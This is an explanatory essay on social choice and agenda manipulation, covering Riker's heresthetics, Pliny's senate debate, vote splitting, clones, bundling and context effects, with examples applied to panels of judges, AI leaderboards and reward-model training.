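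A panel of copies also makes any cycles easier for an agenda setter to find. If the judges are nine copies of a model the setter can access, the setter can run the comparisons privately beforehand and choose the order that leads to the result they want.

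## Riker's heresthetics: restructuring the choice

Majority cycles are rare in national elections, where parties have no reason to create them, but in a smaller body someone who is about to lose may have a very good reason to do so. William Riker studied how such people turn defeat into victory, and he called the skill heresthetics, a word he coined from the Greek for choosing.

In a passage that Tulis (1991) quotes in *Comment*, Riker wrote that rhetoric is persuasion, whereas with heresthetic, conviction is "at best secondary or not involved at all". A heresthetician changes the choice people face so that their existing wants produce a different decision, while a persuasive speaker changes the wants themselves.

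Riker's two main books on heresthetics, *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) and *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), describe three ways to restructure a choice. Agenda control covers the list of answers, their order and the method of voting. Strategic voting means voting against one's own preference to get a better result, as judges who look ahead sometimes do. It also includes vote trading, in which members support each other's proposals. Manipulation of dimensions means introducing a new criterion so that people compare the same answers differently. Agenda control and strategic voting can work without changing any judge's ranking, but a new criterion works by changing some rankings, which makes it hard to distinguish from persuasion.

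### The trial of Dexter's freedmen

One of Riker's cases comes from the Roman Senate and closely resembles a panel of judges choosing among three answers. The consul Afranius Dexter died violently in June of AD 105. Nobody knew whether he had killed himself, his freedmen (former slaves) had murdered him, or they had killed him on his orders. The senator Pliny the Younger described the debate in a letter to the jurist Titius Aristo, translated in Roman Letters. Pliny proposed releasing the freedmen after interrogation. A second proposal was to banish them to an island, and a third was to put them to death.

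According to *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), the Senate would normally have voted first on whether to acquit and then, if it refused, on banishment or death. Senators voted by moving to one side of the chamber or the other, and the supporters of banishment and of death were already sitting together. Pliny demanded separate counts for acquittal, banishment and death, which would let the largest group win.

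He mainly argued that people who want incompatible things have not agreed on anything. If there were only three judges, he wrote, one for death, one for banishment and one for acquittal, nobody would add the first two votes together to defeat the third. He also appealed to the formula for calling a vote, in which those in favour of "any other course" were told to go and stand with people who thought as they did.

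Pliny then dealt with two objections. The first was that separate counts might let acquittal win, but he did not think voters should choose a method to stop the more humane sentence. The second was that the two harsher groups could vote together against acquittal and settle their own differences afterwards. Pliny answered that the proposals would then no longer have equal chances, and he compared this to a contest in which one gladiator draws a bye and waits to fight the winner of an earlier round.

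The letter gives no numbers. Whitton (2010), in *Pliny, Epistles 8.14*, suggests a split of 45, 25 and 30 per cent that would fit the story. McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public Choice*, assumes that the sentences ran from mild to harsh, with banishment in the middle. The table combines Whitton's split with McLean's ordering, on the assumption that supporters of banishment preferred acquittal to death.

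| Share of senators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Acquit | Banish | Execute |
| 25% | Banish | Acquit | Execute |
| 30% | Execute | Banish | Acquit |

Banishment is the Condorcet winner, since it beats acquittal by 55–45 and death by 70–30. The usual method would have led to banishment, because the senators would have refused to acquit and then preferred banishment to death. In a three-way vote, if every senator had voted for his first choice, acquittal would have won with 45 per cent and banishment would have come last.

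Pliny got his way on the method, but the senator who had proposed death then withdrew his proposal and, with his followers, joined the supporters of banishment. Pliny wrote that the fairness of his demand had convinced the man, but also suspected him of fearing that acquittal would win. With these figures, the move gives banishment 55 per cent, and no group could do better by moving again. If the supporters of death moved back, acquittal would win.

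According to one sentence in the English translation, acquittal had far more supporters than the other two proposals combined. But Pliny would not have needed separate counts if that were true, and elsewhere in the letter he worries that the other two groups will combine to outvote his own. McLean and Whitton both think acquittal had the most supporters but not a majority.

Pliny also never states plainly which sentence won. Whitton argues in the 2010 article that it was banishment, partly because Pliny lists banishment second and reports that the second proposal succeeded and the third fell. But in an undated conference abstract, *The art of persuasion in Pliny, Epistles 8.14*, Whitton writes that Pliny secures an acquittal. Banishment is likelier if all the supporters of death switched to it, as the letter implies.

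Robin Farquharson introduced the letter to modern voting theorists in *Theory of Voting* (1969). He used it as a running example of how people plan their votes when they face two proposals at a time or three at once. Riker retold the story and guessed the split at 45, 35 and 20 per cent, which produces the same winners. In his terms, Pliny tried agenda control by changing the method of voting, and the leader of the death party responded with strategic voting. McLean concludes that the two manoeuvres cancelled out, so the Condorcet winner prevailed.

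They might not have cancelled out in a secret ballot. The senators voted in public and on their feet, and the supporters of death had a leader to follow. Without him, banishment could have overtaken acquittal only if more than two thirds of them had separately decided to abandon their first choice.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* describes Pliny as the chair. In Pliny's letter, though, the consul directs the vote, and Pliny has to make his case amid constant interruptions. He seems to have changed the voting method by arguing for a different one, which any speaker could try.

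### When both sides manoeuvre

Strategic voting can also defeat an agenda setter who controls the list of options. In *Can Populism Be Defended?*, Dowding (2006) imagines nine academics using the Borda count to choose one drink for a reception. Five people from the Business School rank beer first and coffee second, while four teetotal theologians rank coffee first and beer last. With six drinks on the list, coffee beats beer by 40 points to 25.

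The organiser wants alcohol, so he adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the options. The Business School ranks all four between beer and coffee. The theologians rank them at the bottom, below beer. The additions widen the gap between beer and coffee on the Business School's ballots, and beer now wins by 61 to 56. If the theologians see what the organiser is doing, they can pretend to like beer less than the other alcoholic drinks. Beer's score then falls to 45, and coffee wins again.

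Dowding stops there, but the Business School could retaliate by ranking coffee last. This second round of strategic voting would make water win with 52 points, although all nine people prefer coffee to water. In the Senate, by contrast, strategic voting helped the Condorcet winner win.

### A new criterion for the robot panel

Suppose again that the two judges on the robot panel who want a ban (C) rank licences (B) second and free use (A) last. Licences are then the Condorcet winner.

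One of the four judges who want free use argues that licences would hand the trade to a few large firms and keep new ones out. She doesn't mention safety or crowded pavements. The two judges who wanted a ban still do, but they now rank licences last.

| Pair | Before the speech | After the speech |
|---|---|---|
| A (allow) against B (license) | B wins 5–4 | A wins 6–3 |
| B (license) against C (ban) | B wins 7–2 | B wins 7–2 |
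| C (ban) against A (allow) | C wins 5–4 | C wins 5–4 |

No judge's first choice has changed, but the panel now has a majority cycle, so the order of the votes can decide the result. Persuading one of the two judges would have been enough to create the cycle, because A would then beat B by 5–4.

Before the speech, all the judges' rankings fitted a line from permissive to strict, but the options' effects on competition do not follow that order. A judge who cares about competition may therefore rank licences below both extremes, as these two judges now do.

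Whether the speech helps the speaker depends on the agenda. If the judges vote sincerely and compare licences with a ban first, she gets free use. If the chair saves the ban for last, she gets the result she likes least, which she could have avoided by staying silent. If the judges look ahead, she gets free use only when licences enter last. Introducing a new criterion is therefore much safer for someone who also controls the order, or at least knows it.

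She also has to persuade the right judges. If her speech had instead convinced the three who like licences best to rank the ban first, five of the nine would have ranked it first, and it would have won under any voting order.

Riker thought that politicians regularly find criteria that work. Dowding describes Riker's herestheticians as politicians who break up old coalitions by bringing new issues to the front. McKelvey's theorem encouraged Riker's view, but it does not cover a fixed list of answers. With a fixed list, the speaker needs a criterion that changes how enough judges rank the right pair of answers, and such a criterion may not exist.

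### How many real cases are there?

Riker's largest example of a new dimension was slavery. He argued that the losing side in American politics before the Civil War pushed the issue forward because it would split the Democrats, who had been winning elections with both northern and southern votes. A claim like this is hard to establish because, even if the issue was useful to the Democrats' opponents, slavery was a grave moral question that was bound to divide Americans anyway.

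The Powell Amendment, to which Riker gave a chapter in 1986, raises a different difficulty. In 1956 the US House of Representatives considered a bill to help pay for school buildings. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from New York, proposed withholding the money from segregated schools. The House adopted his amendment and then rejected the amended bill. In Riker's account, Republicans who opposed any federal aid to schools voted for the amendment because they knew it would turn southern Democrats against the bill. This was a successful manipulation only if the bill would have passed without the amendment, and the House never took a final vote on that version.

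Riker and the political scientists he trained held that manipulation is everywhere in politics. Dowding reports the critics' reply that Riker and his students surveyed nearly 3,000 years of political activity and found only a dozen or so examples of agenda manipulation. In *Democracy Defended*, Gerry Mackie examined all of these examples and argued that in each case the manipulation did not happen or the evidence for it was extremely weak. Mackie accepts that politicians try to manipulate agendas, but he thinks nobody has shown that an attempt succeeded, because professional politicians are too experienced to fall for it.

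Mackie also saw a contradiction in Riker's position. Riker argued that strategic voting makes it impossible to learn from a vote what people really want. Yet to show that someone manipulated a vote, Riker had to know what the voters wanted. He could avoid the contradiction by inferring their preferences from other evidence, such as letters and speeches, but then it would be harder to claim that those preferences are unknowable.

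The legal scholar Don Herzog found Mackie's response to Riker "so devastating, so mortifying" that he stopped breathing as he read it, according to *In Riker's Footsteps* (2009), a review of three books about Riker's legacy. Dowding calls the response the finest part of Mackie's book but finds the book less convincing on theory. Even if agenda manipulation is rare, he argues, strategic voting may be very common. Almost everyone votes strategically in elections, he says, because the person they would most like to see in office is hardly ever on the ballot. This stretches the term a long way, since someone who votes for the best available candidate is voting sincerely in the usual sense. The supporters of death in the Roman Senate, by contrast, deserted a proposal they could still have voted for.

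Other defenders of democracy had avoided disputing Riker's cases. Some said that cycles were good for democracy, some that deliberation would reduce them, and some that social choice theory was irrelevant to democracy. Mackie (2006) considers these replies sophisticated but too weak to overcome the argument against democracy that others had drawn from the theory.

Mackie's review leaves Riker with little evidence that manipulation is common, but it does not show that it is rare. To prove that someone changed a result, historians must know how the vote would otherwise have gone, and they seldom do. The protection Mackie describes also depends on experience. Judges who are new to a procedure, or who know little about one another's views, may not recognise a manoeuvre in time to counter it.

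### Chief Justices and private papers

Riker chose most of his cases knowing who had won, so they are a poor test of whether heresthetics can predict outcomes. *William H. Riker and the Invention of Heresthetic(s)* (McLean 2002) opens with Riker's hope, expressed in 1961, that legislative strategy, which most writers treated as a mystical art, might turn out to be a science with coherent rules. Heresthetics has since been used to explain political history outside the United States, by McLean for Britain and Jack Nagel for New Zealand, among others, but these studies also explain events after the fact.

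The Chief Justice of the US Supreme Court presides over the private meetings in which the nine justices discuss cases and, when voting with the majority, chooses who will write the Court's opinion. A Chief who is going to lose 5–4 can join the other side, make the vote 6–3, and assign the opinion to whichever of the six would write the narrowest one. The Chief still loses the case but limits what the Court says about it, which may matter more for later cases than the outcome.

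Epstein and Shvetsova (2002), in *Heresthetical Maneuvering on the U.S. Supreme Court*, built a game-theoretic model of a Chief Justice who can manoeuvre in Riker's sense. They used it to predict when a Chief would do so and which devices he would choose, then compared the predictions with records from the private papers of two former justices. They concluded that heresthetics can serve as the foundation of a general theory of politics and is not just the product of one man's genius.

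This is a better test than a collection of famous victories because the model has to specify in advance when a leader will manoeuvre. Private papers can also record what justices thought before their final votes, which the published decisions do not show. It is less clear how far the study answers Mackie, who never denied that leaders try to manipulate decisions. To answer him, the papers would have to show that a case would have come out differently without the Chief's intervention. The Chief also has formal powers that an ordinary panel member lacks.

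### Where persuasion begins

Riker separated heresthetics from persuasion, but his definition makes the two hard to tell apart. He described heresthetics as manipulating the structure of "tastes and alternatives", and changing someone's tastes usually takes persuasion. In the robot example, a speaker persuaded two judges to change their rankings.

One could try to save the distinction by separating judges' beliefs about each answer from the weight they give each criterion. Suppose the two judges give a ban 10 points for clear pavements, licences 4 and free use none. They also believe that licences favour large firms, and deduct 6*w* points for this, where *w* is the weight they give to competition. If nobody has mentioned competition, *w* may be zero, and they rank the answers C, B, A. If the speaker raises *w* above two thirds, the score for licences becomes negative and they fall below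 free use, although the judges' beliefs about what the answers would do haven't changed.

Discover Society's *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners* (2018) describes manipulation of dimensions in a similar way. When persuasion has failed, policy-makers may still win by reframing an unpopular policy to appeal to attitudes people already hold.

But perhaps the two judges had always cared about competition and did not know that licences favour large firms. In that case the speaker persuaded them in the ordinary way, by giving them new information, and they would cast the same votes. Telling the two explanations apart would require asking the judges, before and after the speech, what they believed about licences and how much competition mattered to them. Even then, the answer might be a mixture of both. If the speaker is right about licences, the judges are also better informed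 than before, although the panel's majorities now form a cycle.

Manoeuvres that seem to change only the alternatives may still depend on what people believe. Tulis describes Riker's work with Evelyn Fink on the ratification of the US Constitution, whose supporters kept ratification formally unconditional but informally promised to amend the document later. The promise could win votes from people who still disliked the Constitution as it stood, but only if they believed that the amendments would follow. Tulis also observes that Riker tended to credit rhetoric only with winning citizens' votes for delegates to the ratifying conventions, and treated the rest of the struggle as heresthetics.

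Changing the list can also affect what an answer means. Dowding discusses an example that Mackie took from Arrow, in which a person prefers cold war to hot war, and hot war to disarmament because disarming would mean surrender. If hot war becomes impossible, the person prefers disarmament to cold war. Mackie considers this a reasonable change of preference. Dowding replies that the preference has not really changed, because disarmament without the threat of war is no longer surrender and so is a different option.

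Riker's distinction works best for changes in voting order and for strategic voting, and worst for new criteria. A panel could fix its voting order in advance, but if it also refused to consider new criteria, it might exclude the best objection to an answer as well as the manoeuvre.

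## Splitting, bundling and copying answers

A fixed voting order does not protect a panel if someone can still change the list of answers by splitting one answer into two versions, adding a copy of another, or combining several proposals into a package. Splitting and copying can change the result without a majority cycle, even when one answer would beat each of the others in a pairwise vote. Bundling often involves a majority cycle among packages, which is easy to miss.

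### Splitting the leading answer

Suppose the nine judges decide about delivery robots by plurality rule. Free use (A) gets four votes, licences (B) three and a ban (C) two, so A wins. Then someone replaces A with two versions, one allowing robots at all hours and one allowing them only in the daytime. If A's four supporters divide evenly, each version gets two votes and B wins with three. No judge has changed their mind, and six of the nine still prefer free use to licences.

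The tactic depends on how A's supporters divide. If three of them choose the same version, it ties with B, and if all four do, it wins as before. They can protect themselves by agreeing on one version beforehand, which is easier in an open meeting than in a secret ballot. A setter who wants a ban needs much more luck. With four versions of A and three of B, C could win with two votes only if the other seven judges each choose a different version.

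In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987), the economist Nicolaus Tideman recalls discovering vote splitting at the age of 12, when he and a girl named Michelle were candidates for class treasurer. After a quick calculation, he nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's supporters all preferred Michelle to him, Michelle would have won a two-way contest 23–13. If his own supporters also preferred Michelle to Charlotte, Michelle lost despite being the Condorcet winner.

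To split the vote, Tideman needed only the right to nominate someone. Political parties guard against this by putting up one candidate each, but he points out that doing so also prevents the full electorate from choosing among similar candidates.

### Copying an answer under the Borda count

Adding a similar answer takes votes from the original under plurality rule, but can give the original more points under the Borda count. In a Borda count, each judge gives an answer one point for every answer ranked below it, so judges have more points to hand out when the list is longer.

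The fee proposal (D) from the earlier example works as a slightly worse copy of A, because every judge ranks it immediately below A. Adding it breaks the tie between A and B in A's favour, by 19 points to 13. A supporter of licences could do the same for B by adding a slightly worse version of it.

| Answers on the list | A (allow) | B (license) | C (ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 10 | 10 | 7 |
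| With a worse copy of A | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| With a worse copy of B | 16 | 19 | 9 |
| With a worse copy of C | 14 | 17 | 16 |
| With two worse copies of C | 18 | 24 | 25 |

The copies never come close to winning. A worse copy of A gives A a point from each of the nine judges, since they all rank it below A. It gives B a point only from the three judges who rank B above A. So A gains six points on B, one for each judge who prefers A to B.

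Each worse copy of an answer gains that answer one point on a rival for every judge who prefers it to that rival. Enough copies will therefore put any answer on top, unless every judge prefers the same rival to it. C starts three points behind B and gains two points with each copy, because two judges prefer C to B, so it needs two copies.

The copier also needs the judges to agree that the copy is worse. If they could not tell the two apart and ranked them at random, the original and the copy would share the extra points. Two copies of A would then average 14.5 points each, still ahead of B's 13. Two copies of B would also average 14.5, but A would have 16, so a slightly worse copy helps B's supporters more than a perfect one.

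Pairwise majority votes are less vulnerable to copying. A copy wins and loses against the same rivals as the original, so adding a copy of a losing answer can't stop a Condorcet winner from winning. When there is a cycle, a copy can still change the result. The chair who got the fee adopted in a sequential pairwise vote did this with D, a worse copy of A that had not yet been defeated.

### What counts as a clone

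Tideman called such answers clones. Two or more answers, but not the whole list, are clones if no judge ranks any other answer between them or tied with one of them. A and D are clones because all nine judges put them next to each other. The judges don't have to agree on which of the two is better.

A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone from the list has no effect beyond the set of clones:

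- A clone wins if and only if, after the removal, one of the remaining members of its set wins.
- An answer outside the set wins if and only if it also wins after the removal.

Plurality rule and the Borda count both fail this test. Approval voting, where judges may vote for as many answers as they like, passes only in part. Judges who regard two answers as equally good will probably approve both or neither, so the number of copies makes no difference. But voters in the class election might have approved only their first choices, in which case Tideman would still have won. Some rules that use full rankings do pass, including one he proposed in the same article.

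The definition depends on how judges rank the answers, not on their content. Two very different policies are clones if every judge ranks them next to each other. A single judge who ranks something between two nearly identical texts is enough to stop them from being clones, and a large panel will probably include such a judge. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) therefore measures how close two answers come to being clones. One measure is the share of judges one would have to remove before everyone left ranked the two next to each other.

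On the original robot panel, seven of the nine judges put licences next to a ban, so the measure for that pair is 2/9. For free use and a ban, it is 4/9. With three answers, the average over all pairs is 1/3 whatever the rankings, so licences and a ban are somewhat closer than a typical pair.

A second measure counts how many places apart the voters put the two answers. The two measures can give very different results. In an example with ten voters and 100 candidates, nine voters rank two candidates next to each other and the tenth ranks them first and last. Removing the tenth voter, only a tenth of the electorate, would make the two candidates clones, but making them adjacent in that voter's ranking would take 98 swaps of neighbouring candidates.

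Delemazure proves that, with four or more candidates, the clone-proof rules he studied can fail as soon as clones are slightly imperfect. He also examined Scottish local elections, deliberations by small mock juries and figure-skating judges' scores, and found that approximate clones are common in some of these settings. In this data, however, the closer two candidates were to being perfect clones, the less often removing one changed the winner, especially under the clone-proof rules.

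### Bundling unpopular proposals

Bundling shortens the list by making the judges accept or reject several things together. Suppose three judges each represent one district, and the city may build a parcel station for robots in each district. A station is worth 3 points to the district that gets it and takes 1 point from each of the other two through noise and taxes.

| Proposal | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Vote against building nothing |
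|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station in district 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | Fails 1–2 |
| Station in district 2 | −1 | +3 | −1 | Fails 1–2 |
| Station in district 3 | −1 | −1 | +3 | Fails 1–2 |
| All three stations | +1 | +1 | +1 | Passes 3–0 |

Each station would be rejected if voted on separately, but the package passes unanimously. The economist Anthony Downs called this strategy a coalition of minorities because it unites people who are each outvoted on the question they care about most.

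Here the package leaves everyone better off, and a panel that insisted on separate votes would miss that gain. But a setter can use bundling to pass something wasteful. If each station took 2 points from each of the other districts instead of 1, a package of the first two would give judges 1 and 2 a gain of 1 point each and judge 3 a loss of 4. It would pass 2–1 although the total loss is twice the total gain. The setter could choose which district to leave out.

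Reversing the signs in the table shows how bundling can defeat popular proposals. Suppose the city is considering three safety rules, each of which takes 3 points from a different district and gives 1 point to each of the other two. Each rule would pass 2–1 on its own. Together they leave every district 1 point worse off, so if an opponent combines them in one motion, it fails 0–3.

### When separate votes are harmless

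The usual defence against a package is to divide the question. Under Robert's Rules of Order, a single member can demand separate votes on a motion that combines independent resolutions on different subjects. Kadane (1972), in *On division of the question*, worked out how division affects the result.

Kadane's main assumption is that preferences are separable, meaning that what a judge wants on one question does not depend on how the panel decides the others. The district judges have separable preferences, since each station adds or subtracts the same number of points whatever happens to the other two. He also assumes that judges vote sincerely.

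Kadane proves that if any package beats all the others, it is the one that takes the majority's side on every question. For the parcel stations, that package is to build nothing. If a winning package took the minority's side on some question, the majority on that question would prefer a package that changed only that part. The changed package would then beat the supposed winner.

Therefore, when preferences are separable and one package beats all others, separate votes lead to that package and do no harm. A bundle that passes although every part would fail is a sign that no such package exists. In the parcel station example, each added station pleases only the district that gets it, so no stations beats one by 2–1, one beats two, and two beat three. But three stations beat none by 3–0, which completes a majority cycle, even though a separate vote on any one station has only two possible results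 and seems orderly.

Dividing the question removes this cycle by ruling out the comparison between three stations and none. If each amendment may change only one part, the package that combines the majority's choice on each part is the only one that beats every amendment. The panel then has a stable decision, but everybody may dislike it.

Kadane gives an example with three voters and three proposals, each of which taxes one voter a dollar and gives the other two thirty cents each. All three proposals pass 2–1, leaving each voter forty cents poorer, so Kadane suggests that the committee might do best to adjourn. All three voters would support a single amendment striking out the whole programme, and none would have a reason to ask for it to be divided. Division is therefore an automatic safeguard only if the chair imposes it on people who don't want it.

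If preferences are not separable, separate votes can produce a bad result for a different reason. Suppose the city can afford two parcel stations, and every judge thinks a third would require a ruinous tax rise. Judge 1 wants stations 1 and 2, judge 2 wants 2 and 3, and judge 3 wants 1 and 3. If they vote on the three stations separately and at the same time, and each judge votes for the two they want, all three stations pass 2–1, which is the result every judge ranks last.

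The outcome also depends on whether judges vote sincerely. Judges who know each other can trade votes, so the three district judges might honour an agreement to support all the stations even if the chair puts them to a vote one by one. But a judge whose own station has already passed would be tempted to break the agreement, so a package is a more secure way to make the same deal.

Kadane compared the theory with votes on new or revised state constitutions in the United States between 1967 and 1969. Five states submitted their revisions as a single package, and voters rejected all five. Four others submitted theirs in parts, 37 altogether, and voters approved 35. One would expect this result if most voters favoured reform but each change had a few fierce opponents, who would all vote against a package but, in separate votes, would oppose only the change they disliked.

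The striking contrast among these nine states is not experimental evidence, because the conventions chose how to submit their work. Those that offered a single package may also have proposed more drastic changes. Kadane notes that experts on state constitutions had already given the same advice, to put controversial changes to a separate vote.

### The flying club's choice of aircraft

A setter can also group answers without bundling them, by asking the panel to choose a group first and then an answer from it. Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried this at a large flying club they both belonged to. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote how many aircraft to have and of which kinds. Earlier discussion had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about the rest.

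*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* describes how Levine and Plott designed a club's agenda to lead to the kind of fleet they wanted, and the club chose that kind of fleet. With hundreds of possible fleets, members can't compare every pair in a meeting. They have to vote on questions such as the size of the fleet, and each question is a choice between one set of fleets and another.

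A member's vote is harder to predict when the choice is between groups of answers than when it is between single answers. In the robot panel, the chair might first ask whether to have robots at all, which puts A and B in one group and C in the other. A judge might vote for the group that contains his or her favourite answer, or against the group that contains the worst one. The table shows the result of each possible first vote if all nine judges follow the same rule.

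| First vote | Judges follow their favourite | Judges avoid their last choice |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, against C | Group wins 7–2, then A beats B | C wins 5–4 |
| B or C, against A | Group wins 5–4, then B beats C | A wins 6–3 |
| A or C, against B | Group wins 6–3, then C beats A | B wins 7–2 |

The chair can get any of the three answers from either type of judge, but has to ask a different first question for each type. Suppose the chair wants free use and first asks whether to have robots at all. The result will be free use if the judges follow their favourites, but a ban if they avoid their last choices.

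*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) handles this problem by treating each person's decision rule as random, so the setter needs to know only how likely people are to use each rule. Suppose each robot judge is equally likely to use either of the two rules in the table, and the first vote is A or B against C. Under both rules, the four judges in the top row of the original panel vote for the group, and the two who want a ban vote against it. The three who like licences best vote for the group only if they follow their favourite. The group needs at least one of their votes to win, and A then beats B, so the chair who wants free use has a 7/8 (87.5 per cent) chance of getting it.

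The other answers are riskier to aim for. If the chair sets "A or C" against B in the first vote, B wins 69 per cent of the time and C wins 31 per cent. No other first vote gives B or C a better chance.

In *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, Levine and Plott (1975) claimed that how alternatives are grouped is a major influence on what a group chooses, that this influence is systematic enough to model, and that it matters in practice. They published the work as a law review article in 1977 and an economics article in 1978.

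The club's decision alone could not establish these claims, since its members might have chosen the same fleet under another agenda. Levine and Plott therefore ran several series of laboratory experiments on voting between sets. They concluded that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". Agenda control appeared possible within a range of circumstances, but they did not yet know the limits of that range or the exact principles behind the influence.

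To repeat the trick, a setter needs a good estimate of how members rank the final answers and how they vote between groups. The members must also be unable to see where each vote leads. If the robot judges looked ahead, they would treat each group as the answer that would win within it, and the results would match the right-hand column of the table. An informal show of hands on the final answers could be enough to show members where the votes lead. The setter must also stop members from regrouping the answers, which any member might propose after losing a vote.

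### Copies in rankings of AI models

Developers of AI models can benefit from copies even when the judges agree about quality. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn these votes into a ranking. This gives each AI model *j* a quality score *R*<sub>j</sub> and assumes that *j* beats *k* with probability e<sup>R<sub>j</sub></sup>/(e<sup>R<sub>j</sub></sup> + e<sup>R<sub>k</sub></sup>).

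Votes are limited, and the leading models are close in strength. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model at the time of writing would beat the one in twentieth place only 58 per cent of the time. They also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who submitted two identical copies of a model and found them ranked several places apart. The copies' margins of error overlapped, so a careful reader would have treated them as tied, but Arena's ranking did not allow ties.

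A developer who cares only about the rank of its best-placed entry can exploit this noise. Suppose two equally good models compete for first place, so each has a 50 per cent chance. If one developer also enters a copy of its model, each of the three entries has a one-in-three chance, and that developer comes first two times out of three. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect.

The copy also changes the competition slightly, because it is compared with the other models too, and this may help or hurt the original. Hays and colleagues prove that this second effect is small when there are many votes per pair. Submitting a copy is therefore worthwhile when the model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first. In simulations based on Arena data, some models rose substantially in the ranking after their developers submitted one or a few copies. With unlimited votes,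 the advantage would disappear, because identical models would get identical scores.

Hays and colleagues propose asking developers to rank their own models. If the votes place a developer's models in a different order, those models all receive the lowest of their scores. A developer with two identical copies must rank one above the other, and if the lower-ranked copy scores higher by luck, both receive the lower score. The method limits the benefit from copying but does not eliminate it, and the limit shrinks as the number of votes per pair grows.

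The noise that makes copies worthwhile is also common in other rankings. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines 14 public benchmarks of models' performance on tasks and estimates how much of the winner's score is luck. In seven of them, correcting for luck changed the top score by more than one percentage point. In 12, the evidence was too weak to distinguish the first-placed model from at least one other. Anyone who can enter several near-identical models in such a contest therefore has more chances of getting a lucky top score.

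### Copies in the data that train AI models

Copies can also affect which answers an AI model learns to produce. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm uses their choices to train a reward function, which can score any answer. Developers then train the model to produce answers that score highly.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the standard algorithm is sensitive to near-duplicates for much the same reason as the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the total number of votes it gets in all its pairwise contests. On the robot panel, A's 10 points are the six votes it gets against B and the four it gets against C. The standard algorithm likewise ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others in the data. If one kind of answer appears many times, the win rate against that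 kind counts many times. Unlike the lottery-ticket effect, this problem remains no matter how many comparisons one collects, because it comes from disagreement among the people judging.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrated this with the instruction "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who gave different weight to food, art and romance. With the original set of descriptions, the trained reward function gave the highest average score to descriptions about romance. After the researchers added near-copies, without changing the simulated annotators' tastes, it gave the highest score to descriptions about art.

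To correct for this, the researchers give less weight to answers that have close neighbours. If every possible answer is a point in a square, each answer in the data is weighted by the area that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. With answers at three of the corners, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside one of the answers weighted 0.375 raises the pair's combined weight to only 0.42. If every answer counted equally, the pair's share would rise from a third to a half. With weights of this kind, the scores for the three Paris topics hardly changed when the researchers added copies.

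The experiment used one instruction and simulated annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues say that it does not show how common the problem is in practice. Real descriptions of Paris may mix the three topics more evenly. The remedy also depends on how one measures similarity. The proof assumes that answers close together on that measure are worth nearly the same to every annotator. But a computer could rate two texts that differ only by the word "not" as near-copies when a judge would consider them opposites.

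## How the options on offer change a single judge's verdict

The tactics described so far, which split, copy or bundle answers, work with rankings the judges already have. But adding an answer can also change a single judge's ranking, so that a judge who preferred A to B comes to prefer B once C is on the list. Psychologists call this a context effect.

### Three bids that could help a rival

Suppose a judge has to choose a company to inspect the city's delivery robots. North offers 10 inspections a year for £10,000 and South offers 14 for £14,000. The judge slightly prefers North. Someone who wants South to win could add any one of the following bids.

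| Added bid | Why South may now look better | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 18 inspections for £18,000 | South is now in the middle on price and on inspections | Compromise |
| 11 inspections for £13,900 | For £100 more, South gives three more inspections | Contrast |
| 13 inspections for £15,000 | South is cheaper and gives more inspections | Attraction |

North and South offer what they did before. In the attraction effect, the added bid is a decoy that is worse than South's in every respect but includes more inspections than North's. Simonson and Tversky proposed two hypotheses that cover all these cases. The first is that people avoid extremes, and the second is that they judge a trade-off by comparing it with the others available.

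Legal decisions show the same tendencies. Across five experiments in *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making* (Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky, 1996), people rated an option more favourably when it lay between two others than when it was at one end of the list (a compromise effect). They also rated an option more favourably when the list contained a similar but clearly inferior one (a contrast effect).

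One judge's changed ranking can decide a close vote. On the nine-judge robot panel, a ban (C) beats free use (A) by 5–4. Suppose someone proposes letting robots onto the roads as well, and one of the five judges who preferred a ban now sees free use as the moderate course and so ranks it above a ban. Free use then beats a ban by 5–4 and licences (B) by 6–3. If free use also beats the new proposal, it is the Condorcet winner.

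A longer list can also make every answer look worse. Guthrie (2003), in *Panacea or Pandora's Box?*, describes an experiment in which visitors to a science museum stated the most they would pay for magazine subscriptions. On average, they offered $22.60 for a subscription considered alone and $19.74 each when they priced four together. The usual explanation is that comparison draws attention to each option's weaknesses, which people weigh more heavily than its strengths. This need not change how a judge ranks the answers, but under the successive procedure it could lead a judge to reject an answer that would have seemed acceptable alone.

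Guthrie, writing about negotiation, argues that lawyers are less prone to such effects than their clients, and so can protect a client from a misleading list of options or draw one up to win concessions from the other side.

### A changed ranking or a missing verdict?

Removing a popular answer is easy to mistake for a context effect. If judges have fixed rankings and vote for the best answer available, a new answer can take votes from the existing ones but cannot give them any. Economists call this regularity. If South's share of the votes rises by more than chance would explain after someone adds a third bid, some judges must have changed how they rank South. Its share can fall without any change in their rankings.

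A jury in Michigan tried Ronald August, a white policeman who had shot a black teenager, Auburey Pollard, at the Algiers Motel during the Detroit riots of 1967. The judge allowed only two verdicts, innocent or guilty of first-degree murder, although both the prosecution and the defence objected. The jury acquitted August, and many lawyers blamed the lack of any verdict between those two.

The psychologist Neil Vidmar tested this idea by giving simulated jurors a similar shooting case. Kaplan and Simon (1972) give his main figures in *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim*.

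| Verdicts on offer | Innocent | First-degree murder | Second-degree murder or manslaughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 8% | 8% | 84% |
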